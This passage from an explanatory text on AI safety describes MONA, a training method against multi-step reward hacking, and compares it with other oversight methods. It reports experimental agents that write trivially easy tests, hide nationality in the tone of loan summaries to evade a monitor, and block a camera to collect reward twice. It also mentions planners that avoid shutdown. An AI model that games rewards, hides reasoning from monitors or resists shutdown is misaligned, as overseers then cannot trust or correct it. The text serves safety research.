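A planner can also exploit a flawed preference model through a series of steps, each of which looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to care only about the reward for its next action. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

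$$\text{ordinary training: }\;r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: }\;r(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

Here $V(s')$ is the reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. In the oil problem, a planner with a horizon of one leased the land because drilling paid nothing immediately. If an overseer gives drilling an approval of 70, the same planner drills. It gets its foresight from the overseer and gains nothing from steps that pay off only in ways the overseer didn't expect. (A short horizon can also help a planner with an inaccurate world model, but that is a separate benefit.)

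#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three small settings in which ordinary reinforcement learning produces such a strategy. In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earns reward for tests that are correct, whether or not they cover the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. The MONA agent received less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

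In another setting, a language model summarised a loan application, then made a decision based on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA agent did about as well as it could without using nationality.

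The third setting is a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyses data from the original experiments, in which ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. The MONA agent did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

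The results are clear, but the settings were very simple. The two tasks with language models had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three tasks so that the undesirable strategy needed more than one step.

#### What the overseer must not see

The approval has to come from a prediction of what will happen. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent for it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the decision-making model finish the job and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

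Approval therefore takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge many individual steps. Heath tried to replace the perfect overseer in the camera game with a learned one. The best version produced no reward hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The pilot was small, with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent mostly failed to complete the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval would stay safe with a more capable agent.

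#### What is lost

MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer wouldn't recognise. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They think the method is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

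MONA doesn't stop a bad action that works in a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The agent may also try to persuade the overseer that a bad action is useful. And since MONA only removes an incentive from training, a model that learned to pursue long-term goals in some other way may still do so.

The overseer therefore needs steps small enough to judge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how small they would have to be for a strongly superhuman system. A longer optimisation horizon makes the agent more capable, but in the camera game it also made the trick more likely.

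### What each method must get right

All these methods replace trust in the preference model with trust in something else:

| Method | What has to be right | What happens if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Asking, as in an assistance game | The true preferences are among those the planner considers, with a reasonable probability, and it understands how people choose | It stops asking too soon or misreads the answers |
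| A shutdown mechanism the planner must obey | The mechanism works, and the planner can't profitably avoid it | The planner keeps the switch from ever being used |
| Quantilizer | The base plans are safe on average, and there is a limit on how good their unmeasured effects can be | Rare disasters in the base plans become much more likely |
| Worst-case choice | The true utility is on the list, and doing nothing is acceptable | It either does harm or does nothing |
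| MONA | The overseer can judge every single step without seeing the outcome | The agent learns bad steps that look good |

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. A designer can inspect a sample of a quantilizer's base plans, although the sample would probably miss very rare disasters. An overseer can have colleagues review some of the steps it approved. Checking whether a prior over utilities includes the true utility function is much harder, because an error in the prior also distorts how the planner interprets evidence of that error.

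The methods can also be combined. A planner trained with MONA could still ask questions, and a shutdown mechanism is useful with any of them. But the combination protects less than it seems to if the same people supply the answers, the base plans and the approval. If those people all overlook the harm that a refrigerant does to the ozone layer, their answers, base plans and approval will all reflect the same mistake.
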